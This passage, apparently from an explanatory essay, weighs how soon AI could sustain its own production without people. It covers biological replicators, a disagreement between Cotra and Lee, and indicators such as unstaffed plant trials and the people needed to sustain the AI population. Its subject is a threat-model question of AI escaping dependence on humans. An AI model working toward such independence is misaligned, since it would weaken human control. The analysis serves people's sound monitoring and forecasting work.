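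Forethought places this kind of technology in its third stage. Small objects can be built faster than large ones, and some bacteria can double in hours. Bacteria may be too simple to build an industry, so Forethought also considers animals with brains. Fruit flies can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. To be useful, the new replicators would have to build more complex machines as well as copies of themselves, either by instinct or on instructions from AI. Forethought takes days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast machines could eventually double, but doesn't claim that such machines are close.

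This route would largely avoid the problem of parts closure, because a cell makes its own parts from simple chemicals. Lee doubts that it could be developed quickly. Engineers still can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch, though aeroplanes outperform birds in other respects, and nobody knows how to manufacture a hand that heals after a cut. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra disagrees, and thinks it is hard to show that AI far beyond human ability would have only a very low chance of making such discoveries quickly.

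Neither has much direct evidence. Living cells show that small replicators are possible, and brains show that cells can compute. But no one has built an artificial cell that could run an AI system or build a machine that runs one. The research would also need laboratories that depend on present industry, so even this route would start with AI needing people.

### Signs that closure is approaching

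Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch in robotics. Cotra would track the quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoid robots companies make each year, and progress in general-purpose control. If progress in general-purpose control stalled over the next few years, Cotra would move the forecast for the robot route later. Lee would watch cost and ease of repair especially closely, and would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were mediocre.

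Lee and Cotra disagree about specialised robots. Lee thinks rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people still had an essential role, since specialised machines usually leave some work for a person. Cotra would count any automation that replaced people in AI production, including specialised robots. Lee's indicator seems better suited to the last few percent of tasks to be automated, and Cotra's to everything before that.

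The measure Cotra most wants is the number of people needed to sustain the present AI population, and how it changes over time. The closure studies suggest some additional ones:

- how long a chip plant, mine or power station can run with nobody on site, including unplanned repairs
- how many essential inputs still have no source that works without people
- how long the stock of each such input would last, compared with the time it would take to replace it
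- whether robots can build and maintain a second generation that can do the same, as in the NASA team's Fertility Test

The second and third measures are more informative than closure by mass, which would barely register a complete lack of chips. Similarly, the share of automated tasks doesn't show whether the remaining tasks are essential.

Trials without staff would be the most direct evidence, but companies have little commercial reason to run them early. When AI first becomes able to run a plant alone, it will probably do so very badly, and the owner will keep the workers. Cotra makes this point about AI research, which nobody would hand over to barely adequate systems. AI could become able to run production alone without anyone noticing, unless someone deliberately tested for it.
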